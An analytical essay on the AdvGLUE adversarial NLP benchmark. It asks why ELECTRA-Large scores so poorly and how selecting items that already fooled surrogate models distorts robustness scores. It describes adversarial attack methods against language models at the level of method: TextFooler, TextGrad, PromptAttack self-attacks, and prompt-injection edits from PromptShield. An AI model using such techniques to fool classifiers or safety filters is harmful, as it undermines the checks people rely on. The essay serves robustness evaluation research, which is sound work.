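Wang and colleagues tested six pretrained models that had ordinary fine-tuning and four versions of BERT or RoBERTa that had training meant to make them harder to fool. SMART and FreeLB expose a model to harmful changes in its word vectors during training, and InfoBERT uses a method based on information theory.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
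| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 (Large) | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |
| BERT (Large) | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| SMART (BERT) | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |

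ELECTRA ranks first on GLUE and eighth on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues quote its fall in their introduction, but both versions of BERT fall further.

BERT's fall is easier to explain, because BERT was one of the surrogates. RoBERTa was also a surrogate, and it falls 41 points. ELECTRA falls ten points further than RoBERTa, even though it was not a surrogate.

### What the two averages count

The figure of 93.16 is ELECTRA-Large's average accuracy on the development sets of the five tasks that AdvGLUE uses, as the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper shows. People usually call it ELECTRA's GLUE score, and Wang and colleagues do so themselves after mentioning the GLUE leaderboard.

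Clark and colleagues report a lower GLUE leaderboard score for ELECTRA, 89.4, using ensembles of ten fine-tuned models per task. Without ensembles, ELECTRA averages 88.6 over eight tasks on GLUE's test data. Most of the difference between 88.6 and 93.16 comes from the choice of tasks, because the same test results average 91.9 on AdvGLUE's five tasks alone. The three tasks left out include CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which ELECTRA scores only 68.1.

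The development-set average is still the better baseline for measuring the fall, because it measures ELECTRA's performance on roughly the same sentences before AdvGLUE's builders altered them. Subtracting 41.69 from 89.4 would give a smaller fall, but only because 89.4 includes tasks that AdvGLUE doesn't have.

The two averages treat QQP differently. ELECTRA's QQP score is its accuracy (92.56) in the GLUE average, but the mean of accuracy (61.37) and F1 (42.40) in the AdvGLUE average. Using accuracy both times raises the AdvGLUE average to 43.59 and cuts the fall to 49.57 points. FreeLB's GLUE average also uses accuracy alone, while the other eight models' averages include F1. If all ten used accuracy alone, ELECTRA would still rank first on GLUE, with DeBERTa second at 92.93.

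### The fall, task by task

MNLI has two scores, one for "matched" items, from the same kinds of text as the training data, and one for "mismatched" items, from other kinds. The AdvGLUE average first combines these two, as it does QQP's accuracy and F1:

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(58.59+\frac{14.62+20.22}{2}+23.03+57.54+\frac{61.37+42.40}{2}\right)=41.69,$$

with the tasks in the order SST-2, MNLI, RTE, QNLI and QQP. The next table compares these scores with ELECTRA's GLUE scores and with two other models. The fourth column is each task's fall divided by five, which is what it takes off the average.

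| Task | ELECTRA, GLUE | ELECTRA, AdvGLUE | Points off the average | RoBERTa, AdvGLUE | DeBERTa, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1 | 58.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| MNLI | 90.7 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 45.2 | 55.4 |
| RTE | 90.3 | 23.0 | 13.4 | 45.4 | 78.9 |
| QNLI | 95.2 | 57.5 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| QQP | 92.6 | 51.9 | 8.1 | 49.5 | 54.2 |

MNLI and RTE together account for 28.1 points of the 51.5-point fall, or about 55%. If scores had fallen equally on all five tasks, these two would account for 40%.

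ELECTRA averages 56.0 on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, compared with 53.5 for RoBERTa and 56.6 for DeBERTa. On these three tasks alone, ELECTRA would seem slightly more robust than RoBERTa. If it had matched RoBERTa's scores on MNLI and RTE, its overall average would be 51.7, above RoBERTa's 50.21.

The other three scores are still not good. On SST-2, ELECTRA classified 832 of 1,420 reviews correctly, and a program that always answered "positive" would get 830. On QNLI, it did slightly worse than a program that always gave the more common answer. DeBERTa also did no better than such a program on these two tasks, so the problem there isn't specific to ELECTRA.

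### Which items hurt ELECTRA most

Wang and colleagues also give each model's accuracy by type of item, averaged over the tasks in which that type occurs.

| Type of item | ELECTRA | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (nearby word vectors) | 43.1 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 65.1 |
| TextBugger (typos) | 45.1 | 32.0 | 57.2 | 74.9 |
| BERT-ATTACK (contextual words) | 48.0 | 45.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
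| SememePSO (HowNet substitutes) | 46.3 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| CompAttack (mixed) | 47.3 | 33.9 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Changes to sentence structure | 43.5 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Distracting additions | 33.3 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| CheckList templates | 32.2 | 16.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| StressTest number problems | 26.3 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 52.1 |
| ANLI | 26.9 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| AdvSQuAD | 52.6 | 10.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |

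ELECTRA scores lowest on number problems, ANLI, the CheckList templates and distracting additions. Most of these types are hard for every model. On ANLI, ELECTRA's 26.9% is the joint second-best result among the ten models, behind FreeLB's 29.0%.

ELECTRA trails RoBERTa most on machine-altered words, by 12 to 13 points on TextFooler, typos and BERT-ATTACK. It leads by 10 points on ANLI and by nearly 18 on AdvSQuAD, though AdvSQuAD has only 57 items.

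Much of this probably comes from MNLI and RTE rather than from a general weakness to altered words. Each word-level score is an average over five tasks. Suppose each model did as well on the typo items of MNLI and RTE as it did on those tasks overall. To reach its typo average of 45.1, ELECTRA must then have got about 62% right on the other three tasks, and RoBERTa about 65%, so the gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 3 or 4. The averages are also noisy, because some rest on very few items. For BERT-ATTACK, 17 question pairs from QQP count as much as 114 items from MNLI.

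MNLI allows a cleaner comparison because it contains all the ANLI items and number problems. The published percentages are consistent with 766 matched and 1,098 mismatched items, so one can count the correct answers and exclude the ANLI items and number problems. That leaves 1,477 MNLI items made by altering GLUE text.

| Model | Correct on 1,477 altered MNLI items | Correct on 387 ANLI items and number problems |
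|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 16% | 27% |
| BERT | 30% | 18% |
| RoBERTa | 50% | 22% |
| DeBERTa | 59% | 37% |

ELECTRA's trouble with MNLI therefore comes almost entirely from altered text. It beats both BERT and RoBERTa on the items that people wrote or built from templates, but it has the lowest score of all ten models on the altered items.

### Does ELECTRA share the surrogates' errors?

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to shared vulnerabilities. These could in principle produce scores far below chance, because a model that made exactly the same mistakes as the surrogates would get every filtered item wrong.

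The scores of BERT and RoBERTa make this hard to believe for MNLI and RTE. The versions in the table are second copies of the surrogates, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned from different random seeds. A second copy should share more of the surrogate's weaknesses than a different model does. Yet BERT and RoBERTa got 40% and 45% of the RTE items right, while ELECTRA got 23%. On the altered MNLI items, BERT and RoBERTa got 30% and 50%, while ELECTRA got 16%.

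ELECTRA could still do worse than the copies if it were simply easier to fool. But then it should also do worse on the other three tasks, where it matches or beats RoBERTa. Two studies outside AdvGLUE also give little sign of a general weakness:

- *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) ran six attacks on ten pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model and a further fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning made the eight BERT-type models less robust and the two ELECTRA-type models more robust. This measures a change, though, and a model can improve and still be fragile.
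- *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) tested ELECTRA-Base, a smaller version, on questions about passages with a misleading sentence added, the same kind of attack that produced AdvGLUE's AdvSQuAD items. Its score was about 69%, against 85% on ordinary questions. That is a fall of 17 points, on text that had not gone through AdvGLUE's transfer filter.

ELECTRA's pretraining method is also unlikely to explain the fall. DeBERTa-v3, a later model pretrained in the same way, correctly answers 79.0% of AdvGLUE's RTE development items after plain fine-tuning.

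A habit of favouring one answer can't explain the RTE score either. ELECTRA's pretraining teaches it to spot words that don't belong, which might lead it to label any odd-looking pair "does not follow", but always giving that answer would score 59.5%, because it is correct for 181 of the 304 RTE items. Always answering "follows", which is correct for the other 123, would score 40.5%. ELECTRA got only 70 items right, so it must have been wrong on at least 53 of the "follows" items and at least 111 of the "does not follow" items.

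### Did a fine-tuning run go wrong?

ELECTRA-Large is prone to failed fine-tuning runs. In *HyPe*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it three times on each of four small GLUE tasks. Its average score on CoLA was 46.41, with a standard deviation of 32.83. Two runs near 69.6 and one at zero would give those figures. A model that gives the same answer to every sentence scores zero on CoLA.

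On RTE, however, the three runs were consistent, with an average of 88.33 and a standard deviation of 0.45. A run that collapsed as on CoLA would give the same answer to every item, which would score 40.5% or 59.5% on AdvGLUE's RTE items, well above ELECTRA's 23%. On MNLI, giving the same answer every time would score between 30% and 38%, depending on the answer, while ELECTRA scored 17.9% over all items.

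The GLUE scores also suggest that training worked. Wang and colleagues say they followed ELECTRA's official settings, but on most tasks they trained for two passes over the data rather than the three that Clark and colleagues used. They also set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 0.01 instead of zero. These changes don't appear to have lowered the scores. ELECTRA's 90.25 on the RTE development set is higher than the median of 88.0 that Clark and colleagues report from ten runs.

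A subtler version of this explanation is that two runs might do equally well on ordinary text but very differently on altered text. Wang and colleagues report a single AdvGLUE score for ELECTRA, so the variation between runs is unknown. MNLI and RTE normally have separately fine-tuned models, so both runs would have to be unlucky, unless the RTE model was fine-tuned from the MNLI model. Clark and colleagues did this for their leaderboard entry because it improves RTE scores. Wang and colleagues don't mention doing it, but it would fit their high RTE score on ordinary data, and a single MNLI model that handled altered text badly could then have lowered both AdvGLUE results.

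### Did someone mix up the labels?

Programs store labels as numbers. If a model learns that 0 means "follows" and 1 means "does not follow", and the scoring program uses the opposite coding, every right answer counts as wrong and every wrong answer as right. With two labels, a true accuracy of $a$ becomes a score of $1-a$.

ELECTRA would then have 234 correct answers out of 304 (77.0%) instead of 70. That is in the range one might expect from a strong model, since ALBERT got 222 right (73.0%) and DeBERTa 240 (78.9%).

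This is suggestive, but reversing the labels would raise any two-class score below 50%. BERT's RTE score would become 59.5%, and there is no reason to think that BERT's labels were wrong. ELECTRA's case is different because the anomaly is so large and there is no good alternative explanation.

MNLI is harder to judge because it has three labels. A mix-up that moved all three would mark every right answer wrong, and the model would get credit only for errors that happened to match the scrambled key. A score of 17.9% would then be compatible with any true accuracy up to 82%, so it can't show whether the model was good. If the mix-up swapped only two labels, right answers with the third label would still be marked correct.

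ELECTRA's results on altered and human-written MNLI items are fairly consistent with a scrambled answer key. ELECTRA comes last on the altered text, where other models do well, but is near the top on ANLI, where they do badly. Scoring correct answers as wrong would produce this kind of reversal. Errors that ELECTRA shares with the surrogates might also produce it, because the transfer filter applied to most of the altered items and may not have applied to ANLI.

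ELECTRA and FreeLB are the only two models for which the appendix gives one GLUE score for MNLI instead of two, and no F1 for QQP. Perhaps a different program evaluated these two. FreeLB's MNLI results are also unusual. It has the best ANLI score of the ten models but only 30% on the altered items, compared with 50% for RoBERTa, the model it builds on. Its RTE score of 62.2% looks normal, though, and a difference in how two people filled in a table is weak evidence that the program differed.

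ELECTRA scored above 90% on the ordinary MNLI and RTE development sets, which is impossible with scrambled labels. If the labels were mixed up, it must have happened only when Wang and colleagues ran the model on AdvGLUE, and only for these two tasks. This could happen if they used separate programs for the two benchmarks, but no source found so far confirms or rules it out.

Reversing the RTE score alone would raise ELECTRA's AdvGLUE average from 41.69 to 52.5. If its true MNLI score were also as high as RoBERTa's, the average would be 58.0, and the fall from GLUE would be 35 points, close to that of T5 or ALBERT.

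### Has anyone repeated the test?

A search of research papers and the web found no independent run of ELECTRA-Large on AdvGLUE. The search did not cover code repositories, which could contain an unpublished run. The leaderboard on the AdvGLUE website lists ELECTRA at 0.4169, but this is the same result, entered by the University of Illinois, where the benchmark's lead developers worked.

Several later papers run related experiments, but none of them tests ELECTRA on AdvGLUE. Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, argue that pretraining like ELECTRA's should make models more robust, and they compare about 20 models and training methods on AdvGLUE's development items. ELECTRA isn't among them, even in the appendix. *HyPe* includes ELECTRA-Large in its GLUE experiments but uses only BERT-Large on AdvGLUE. Its baseline accuracies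 for BERT-Large match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal on every task, so they are almost certainly copied. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) applies its training method to BERT-Base and DeBERTa-Large, and *Self-Evolution Learning for Discriminative Language Model Pretraining* (2023) uses BERT and RoBERTa.

BERT-Large has had something closer to a second test. Zhao and Mao quote results from another group, which fine-tuned the model and ran it on the development items. BERT-Large scored 41.7% on RTE and 38.5% on QQP, close to the 40.5% and 37.9% that Wang and colleagues found on the test items. The SST-2 scores differ more (47.6% against 33.0%), but the development set has only 148 SST-2 items. So the original evaluation seems sound, at least for BERT on RTE.

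The same check for ELECTRA would now take little work. The AdvGLUE test set was released with its labels on 25 January 2024, and Intel's *Adversarial GLUE Evaluation Suite* can run a named model on both GLUE and AdvGLUE. A researcher would fine-tune ELECTRA-Large on RTE and MNLI from several random seeds, run each copy on the released items, and count how often it gave each answer for each correct label.

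The explanations predict different results for RTE. If ELECTRA shares the surrogates' errors, most copies should again get about 70 of the 304 items right. If the original run was a fluke, the copies should vary widely or cluster well above 70. If someone mixed up the labels, the copies should get around 234 right. The ordinary GLUE development items, also in the released file, help prevent a repeat of that mistake, because a program with the RTE labels reversed would score ELECTRA at about 10% on them instead of 90%.

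## How much of the gap comes from choosing examples that already fooled models?

Choosing test items because other models failed on them can lower a model's score by 40 points or more, even if nobody changes the text. The exact share of the AdvGLUE gap that comes from this selection effect is unknown, because calculating it requires scores on the valid texts that the transfer filter discarded, and no study found so far reports them. The available results suggest that the effect is large and that it lowers some models' scores more than others.

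### What a score on filtered items estimates

A score on AdvGLUE's curated items looks like the chance that a model classifies attacked text correctly. Because of the transfer filter, it actually estimates

$$P(g \text{ right} \mid f_1, f_2, f_3 \text{ all wrong}),$$

where $g$ is the target and $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the three surrogates, all reading the same altered text. The two chances are equal only if the surrogates' failures carry no information about the target's.

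Suppose that 90% of texts are easy, and every model gets each of them wrong with probability 0.05. The other 10% are hard, and every model gets each of them wrong with probability 0.8. Within each group, the models err independently. Any model then scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5% on the whole collection. The share of texts on which three models all fail is

$$0.9\times 0.05^3 + 0.1\times 0.8^3 = 0.0001 + 0.0512 = 0.0513,$$

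and nearly all of those texts are hard. A fourth model, exactly as good as the other three, gets about 20% of them right.

| Texts in the test | Share of the collection | Hard texts among them | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Those one other model failed | 12.5% | 64% | 47.0% |
| Those two other models failed | 6.6% | 97% | 22.5% |
| Those three other models failed | 5.1% | 99.8% | 20.2% |

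The fourth model loses 67 points even though nobody attacked it and it is no worse than the models used to select the test examples. If errors were independent across the whole collection, with no group of harder examples, the three failures would be due to chance and the fourth model would still score 87.5%.

The filter also enlarges the differences between models. A better model that fails on 60% of the hard texts instead of 80% scores 89.5% on the whole collection, a lead of two points. On the filtered texts, it scores 40% against the weaker model's 20%, a lead of 20 points. The larger gap can be useful for comparing models on hard text, but neither score is the share of all attacked text that a model can handle.

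### A second training run gets half of them right

The three surrogates score zero on the curated items because the items were chosen to fool all three. Wang and colleagues also trained second copies of RoBERTa-Large and BERT from different random seeds. On the six types of text that automatic attacks produced, the second RoBERTa-Large averages 55% correct, with a range of 49.8% to 60.5%, and the second BERT averages 41%, with a range of 32.0% to 45.9%.

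More than half of the RoBERTa surrogate's failures on these items are specific to one training run. A copy from another training run, with the same architecture, pretraining and training data, avoids most of the surrogates' mistakes, even though two of the three surrogates were built on RoBERTa.

Even so, the copy may not handle the altered text well. Random guessing would get about 47% right across the five tasks, so 55% is close to what a model would score if its answers on these items were largely luck. This is plausible given how some attacks work. TextFooler, for example, stops as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, which tends to leave the text just on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary between the labels. A second run puts the boundary in a slightly different place, so the text may land on either side.

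Chance differences between training runs mattered about as much in a separate experiment that used no filter. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) describes two models trained on the same Amazon reviews. Of the texts that fooled one model, the other misclassified 41% of those made with TextFooler, 47% of those made with TextBugger and 58% of those made with PWWS.

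The surrogates' score of zero therefore understates their robustness. The attacks' 6.5% success rate on SST-2 after filtering overstates it, because that rate leaves out valid texts that fooled one surrogate but not all three. Their actual robustness is somewhere in between, and the benchmark's design makes it impossible to say where.

A rough comparison suggests how much the three-model filter adds to the gap. When Li and colleagues attacked BERT-base on MNLI and gave the successful texts to BERT-large, it got 43% right. On AdvGLUE's altered MNLI items, BERT-large gets 30% right. The 13-point difference is about what one might expect from requiring three failures instead of one, but the two sets also differ in their attacks and in how carefully people checked the labels.

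### The case against testing on other models' failures

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building a test set this way. They wrote before AdvGLUE appeared and had datasets such as ANLI in mind. Their main worry is that the method rewards models for being "different without being better". A model can rise on the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the model used to select the items, or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out items that would reveal its own errors. A developer could even do this deliberately by avoiding the selecting model's pretraining data.

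The worked example shows how large this reward can be. A fourth model could have the same error rates as the other three and also have 10% hard texts, but with hard texts that are independent of theirs. It would score 87.5% on both the whole collection and the filtered texts. An equally good model that resembles the surrogates would score 20% on the filtered texts.

Bowman and Dahl also object that the filter removes whatever the selecting model already does well. A test of inference should cover all the skills that inference requires, including those that current models have mastered, or a new model could lose those skills without anyone noticing. They do acknowledge that a test can be smaller if its items are hard. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as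 many.

In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman argues that the absolute score on an adversarially collected test is meaningless. Any person or model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up only of those mistakes. Bowman still considers adversarial collection promising for training data, for studying how models behave and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

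AdvGLUE's filters keep texts that the surrogate models got wrong and most annotators got right. Both criteria widen the gap between human and model scores, whatever the models' real abilities.

### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these objections with 18 pretrained models. They used a method called AFLite, which removes easy items from a dataset. It works in rounds:

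1. Fine-tune a model on part of the training data and record its internal representation of every item.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on those representations, each on a different random subset of the training items.
3. Remove every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat with the remaining items until a round finds few easy training items left to remove.

Phang and colleagues did this with each of the 18 models in turn, on MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then tested fully trained versions of all the models on the remaining examples. Since they altered no text, any fall in score comes from selection alone.

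Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the ordinary MNLI validation items. None scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, and random guessing would score 33%. Selection can therefore produce a fall as large as those in AdvGLUE without any attack. This doesn't show that it did so in AdvGLUE, where the filter worked differently and the texts were actually altered.

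The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one under test, nearly every model dropped several places out of 18, except the weakest, which already ranked too low to drop that far. No model rose. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, because with strong filters all the MNLI scores fell between 35% and 45%, where a few items can change a model's rank. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which were harder to begin with, the better models still tended to score higher, though not in a consistent order.

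ANLI shows the same penalty for the model used to select the examples. In the second and third rounds, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, which scores well below chance on those rounds, while most other models score at about chance.

The surviving items were also the ones people disagreed about. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI and SNLI validation item, and the table gives the average share who chose the accepted label.

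| Model used as the filter | Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI | Agreement on remaining MNLI items | Agreement on remaining SNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| BERT-Large | 85.5% | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| ELECTRA-Large | 90.3% | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

The drop in agreement from 88.5% to 73.2% is larger than it looks, because every item needed at least three of five votes to enter the datasets, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the disputed items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but comparing models on these items depends heavily on labels that people disagree about.

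AdvGLUE is better protected against this second problem because it required four votes out of five for its curated items. It has less protection against unstable rankings. In a later version of their study, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added test sets made with TextFooler, one of the attacks used in AdvGLUE, and again found that the ranking could depend heavily on which model the attack had targeted. They suggest that filtering with several varied models might reduce the penalty for any one of them. AdvGLUE used three models, but all were versions of BERT or RoBERTa.

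### Does ELECTRA's score answer the objection?

Wang and colleagues reply to Bowman and Dahl that systematic curation solves the problem, and cite ELECTRA's low score as evidence. If differing from the surrogate models were an advantage, ELECTRA should have scored higher than RoBERTa.

ELECTRA falls behind RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, where its scores are doubtful. Even if those scores are right, poor results from one model that differs from the surrogates can't rule out that differing from them helps other models.

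Three other models in the same study were not surrogates either. The last column averages each model's scores on the six types of text that automatic attacks produced.

| Model | Relation to the surrogates | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Automatically altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | Second copy | 85.8 | 33.7 | 40.6 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | Second copy | 91.4 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| T5 (Large) | Different model | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.2 |
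| ALBERT (XXLarge) | Different model | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.9 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | Different model | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.5 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | Different model | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 |

T5 is the most telling case because it scores lower than RoBERTa on all five GLUE tasks, by one point on average, but higher on four of the five AdvGLUE tasks, by nearly seven points on average. ALBERT and DeBERTa score slightly higher than RoBERTa on GLUE, and 9 and 11 points higher, respectively, on AdvGLUE. Except for ELECTRA, these results are what we would expect if Bowman and Dahl's objection were right.

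T5 may also have real strengths that GLUE doesn't measure. It gets 69% right on the CheckList templates, which test negation and the order of events, while RoBERTa gets 38%. Those templates weren't written by attacking the surrogates. But T5 does worse than RoBERTa on number problems. The scores alone don't show whether T5 is more robust or just has different weak points.

### Attacking the model under test

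Attacking each model directly can help show how much of the gap comes from choosing examples that already fooled models. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) distinguishes between static tests, which use examples collected earlier, and targeted tests, which run the attack against the model itself. A targeted test is an adaptive attack. It searches for weak points in the model under test, so that model no longer benefits from having different weak points from the surrogates.

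In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran adaptive attacks on RoBERTa-Large and ALBERT-XXLarge, two models also evaluated in AdvGLUE. Their own attack, TextGrad, needs access to the model's internals. It gives every word a probability of being changed and every candidate substitute a probability of being chosen. It then uses the model's gradient to adjust these probabilities, draws words from them and penalises choices that make the sentence less fluent. The table compares two of these attacks with the AdvGLUE scores, using only the matched items for MNLI.

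| Task | AdvGLUE accuracy: RoBERTa | AdvGLUE accuracy: ALBERT | TextFooler success: RoBERTa | TextFooler success: ALBERT | TextGrad success: RoBERTa | TextGrad success: ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| MNLI | 50.8% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| RTE | 45.4% | 73.0% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 83.9% | 87.4% |
| QNLI | 52.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 68.0% | 72.4% |

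On AdvGLUE, ALBERT leads on all four tasks, by nearly 28 points on RTE. That lead disappears when the models are attacked directly. TextFooler and TextGrad both fool ALBERT more often than RoBERTa on RTE and QNLI, and the two models are close on the other tasks. Much of ALBERT's advantage on AdvGLUE therefore seems to come from being unlike the surrogate models. The comparison isn't exact, because AdvGLUE also contains examples that didn't come from word-swap attacks, and Hou and colleagues did not have annotators remove altered texts whose label had changed.

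The transfer filter makes AdvGLUE harder than ordinary attacked text, but a static test set can also understate a model's vulnerability. Its examples weren't chosen to attack the model being tested, so they can miss weaknesses that only that model has. Hou and colleagues' BERT-base model scores 93.1% on ordinary SST-2 reviews and 30.6% on AdvGLUE's. When they attacked it directly, its accuracy fell to 16.0% with TextFooler and 6.0% with TextGrad.

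Part of that extra damage came from letting the direct attacks change up to 25% of the words, while AdvGLUE limited word-level attacks to 15%. At 15%, TextFooler succeeded on 62.8% of the reviews and TextGrad on 77.7%, which leaves BERT's accuracy at about 35% and 21%. AdvGLUE's 30.6% falls between the two. The two biases have opposite effects on the score, so a static score can be close to an adaptive one by coincidence.

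Such an accident matters more when researchers use AdvGLUE to judge a defence. Hou and colleagues trained BERT with several methods meant to make it more robust. The last column gives its average accuracy under four direct attacks: TextGrad, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and BAE.

| Training method | Ordinary SST-2 | AdvGLUE SST-2 | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 30.6% | 11.8% |
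| FreeLB (harmful changes to word vectors) | 93.5% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| ASCC (harmful changes to word vectors) | 87.9% | 40.3% | 12.7% |
| Training on TextFooler's texts | 88.2% | 54.9% | 26.6% |
| Training on TextGrad's texts | 80.4% | 53.5% | 38.3% |

ASCC gains ten points on AdvGLUE but only one under direct attack. It appears to have changed which texts fool BERT without greatly reducing their number. FreeLB loses three points on AdvGLUE and gains five under attack. Training on TextFooler's texts gives the best AdvGLUE score in the table, as expected, since TextFooler supplied some of AdvGLUE's items, but it protects much less well against the other three attacks. The AdvGLUE scores are noisy, however. They are all multiples of 1/144, so they apparently come from 144 reviews, and ASCC's ten-point gain amounts to 14 more reviews classified correctly.

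Adaptive attacks also have a weakness, because their results depend on the attacker's skill. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) asked language models to attack themselves. Their method, PromptAttack, gives a model a text with its correct label and tells it to rewrite the text so that the meaning stays the same but the model's own answer changes. It uses nine different instructions, such as changing at most two letters or adding a meaningless user handle, and the attack succeeds if any of the resulting versions works. Automatic checks reject versions that change too many words or stray too far from the original meaning.

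| Model | AdvGLUE | PromptAttack, best version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 40.8% | 63.2% |

These attack success rates are higher for the adaptive attack than for the static set on all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that AdvGLUE doesn't properly measure the robustness of models like GPT-3.5. But much of the difference comes from the adaptive attack having nine tries. Against GPT-3.5, no single instruction succeeded more than 17% of the time on average, which is less than AdvGLUE's 25.5%.

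The texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself also fooled Llama2-7B 64.9% of the time, while Llama2-7B's own texts fooled it only 50.8% of the time. Llama2-7B was easier to fool than GPT-3.5 but also worse at writing attacks, so its own texts made it look more robust than it was. A stronger attack could lower an adaptive score, so the score is an upper limit on a model's robustness to the permitted changes, provided that the altered texts keep their labels.

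A static set made by attacking one model also doesn't rank that model fairly against others. Lan and colleagues made their edits by attacking the decision model Jev. On PromptShield, a dataset of prompt-injection attempts, the edits that passed their label check fooled Jev on 77.3% of inputs and the five other models on 13.8% to 28.0%. Ranking the six models by those figures would put Jev far behind, but nobody had searched for the other five models' weak points.

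### Comparing each item with its original

A simple improvement is to test the model on the unaltered originals of the same items. Let $A_{\text{GLUE}}$ be its accuracy on ordinary GLUE data, $A_{\text{orig}}$ its accuracy on the originals of the adversarial items and $A_{\text{adv}}$ its accuracy on the altered versions. Then

$$A_{\text{GLUE}} - A_{\text{adv}} = (A_{\text{GLUE}} - A_{\text{orig}}) + (A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{adv}}).$$

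The first bracket is the part of the gap that exists before anyone alters the text, because the chosen sentences were harder than average. The second is the part added by altering them. If a model scored 90% on GLUE, 84% on the chosen sentences before alteration and 50% after it, 6 of the 40 points would come from the choice of sentences.

Xu and colleagues and Lan and colleagues similarly report attack success rates that count only inputs the model first got right. GPT-3.5's rate of 25.5% on AdvGLUE is easier to interpret than a fall between two averages because it excludes items that GPT-3.5 would have failed anyway. This comparison can't cover the human-written items, which have no originals.

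Comparing each altered sentence with its original removes only part of the selection effect. The attacks started from sentences that the attacked surrogate had classified correctly, so most strong models probably classify the originals correctly too. But accuracy doesn't measure how narrow a model's margin was, so the comparison can't identify the lukewarm reviews. The transfer filter also selected for alterations that fooled other models. Both effects are counted in the second bracket, where they look like damage done by the attack.

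### Comparing models at the same difficulty

Another approach is to sort the items by difficulty and report a score for each level. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (2021) proposed giving more weight to harder items and found that better models don't always rank higher. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show how to get from a score on a hard test set back to a score on ordinary data. If $p(h)$ is the share of items with difficulty $h$ and $R(h)$ is the model's accuracy on them, its overall accuracy is

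$$R = \sum_h p(h)\,R(h).$$

A hard test set has more items at high values of $h$. If the items at each level are otherwise typical of that level, $R(h)$ stays the same and only the weights change. The researcher can then measure $R(h)$ on the hard set and apply the ordinary weights to recover the ordinary score. In the worked example, a model gets 95% of easy texts and 20% of hard ones right. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 87.5% again, however many hard texts the test contained.

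Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this calculation on images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often a range of existing systems got it wrong, and sorted the images into five levels. Their hard datasets were half ordinary images and half the hardest ones available. A convolutional network trained on such a dataset, made from CIFAR-10, scored 69.1% on hard test images. The calculation predicted a score of 76.4% on ordinary images, and the network scored 76.7%. A weaker network on the same data scored 26.6% on the hard set. Its predicted score on ordinary images was 33.6%, and it scored 33.8%.

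The method predicted scores less accurately when the hard images were not typical of their difficulty level. In one version, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues picked equal numbers of hard images from every class, which changed the mix of images at each difficulty. For a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the method predicted a score of 78.8%, but the actual score was 75.0%.

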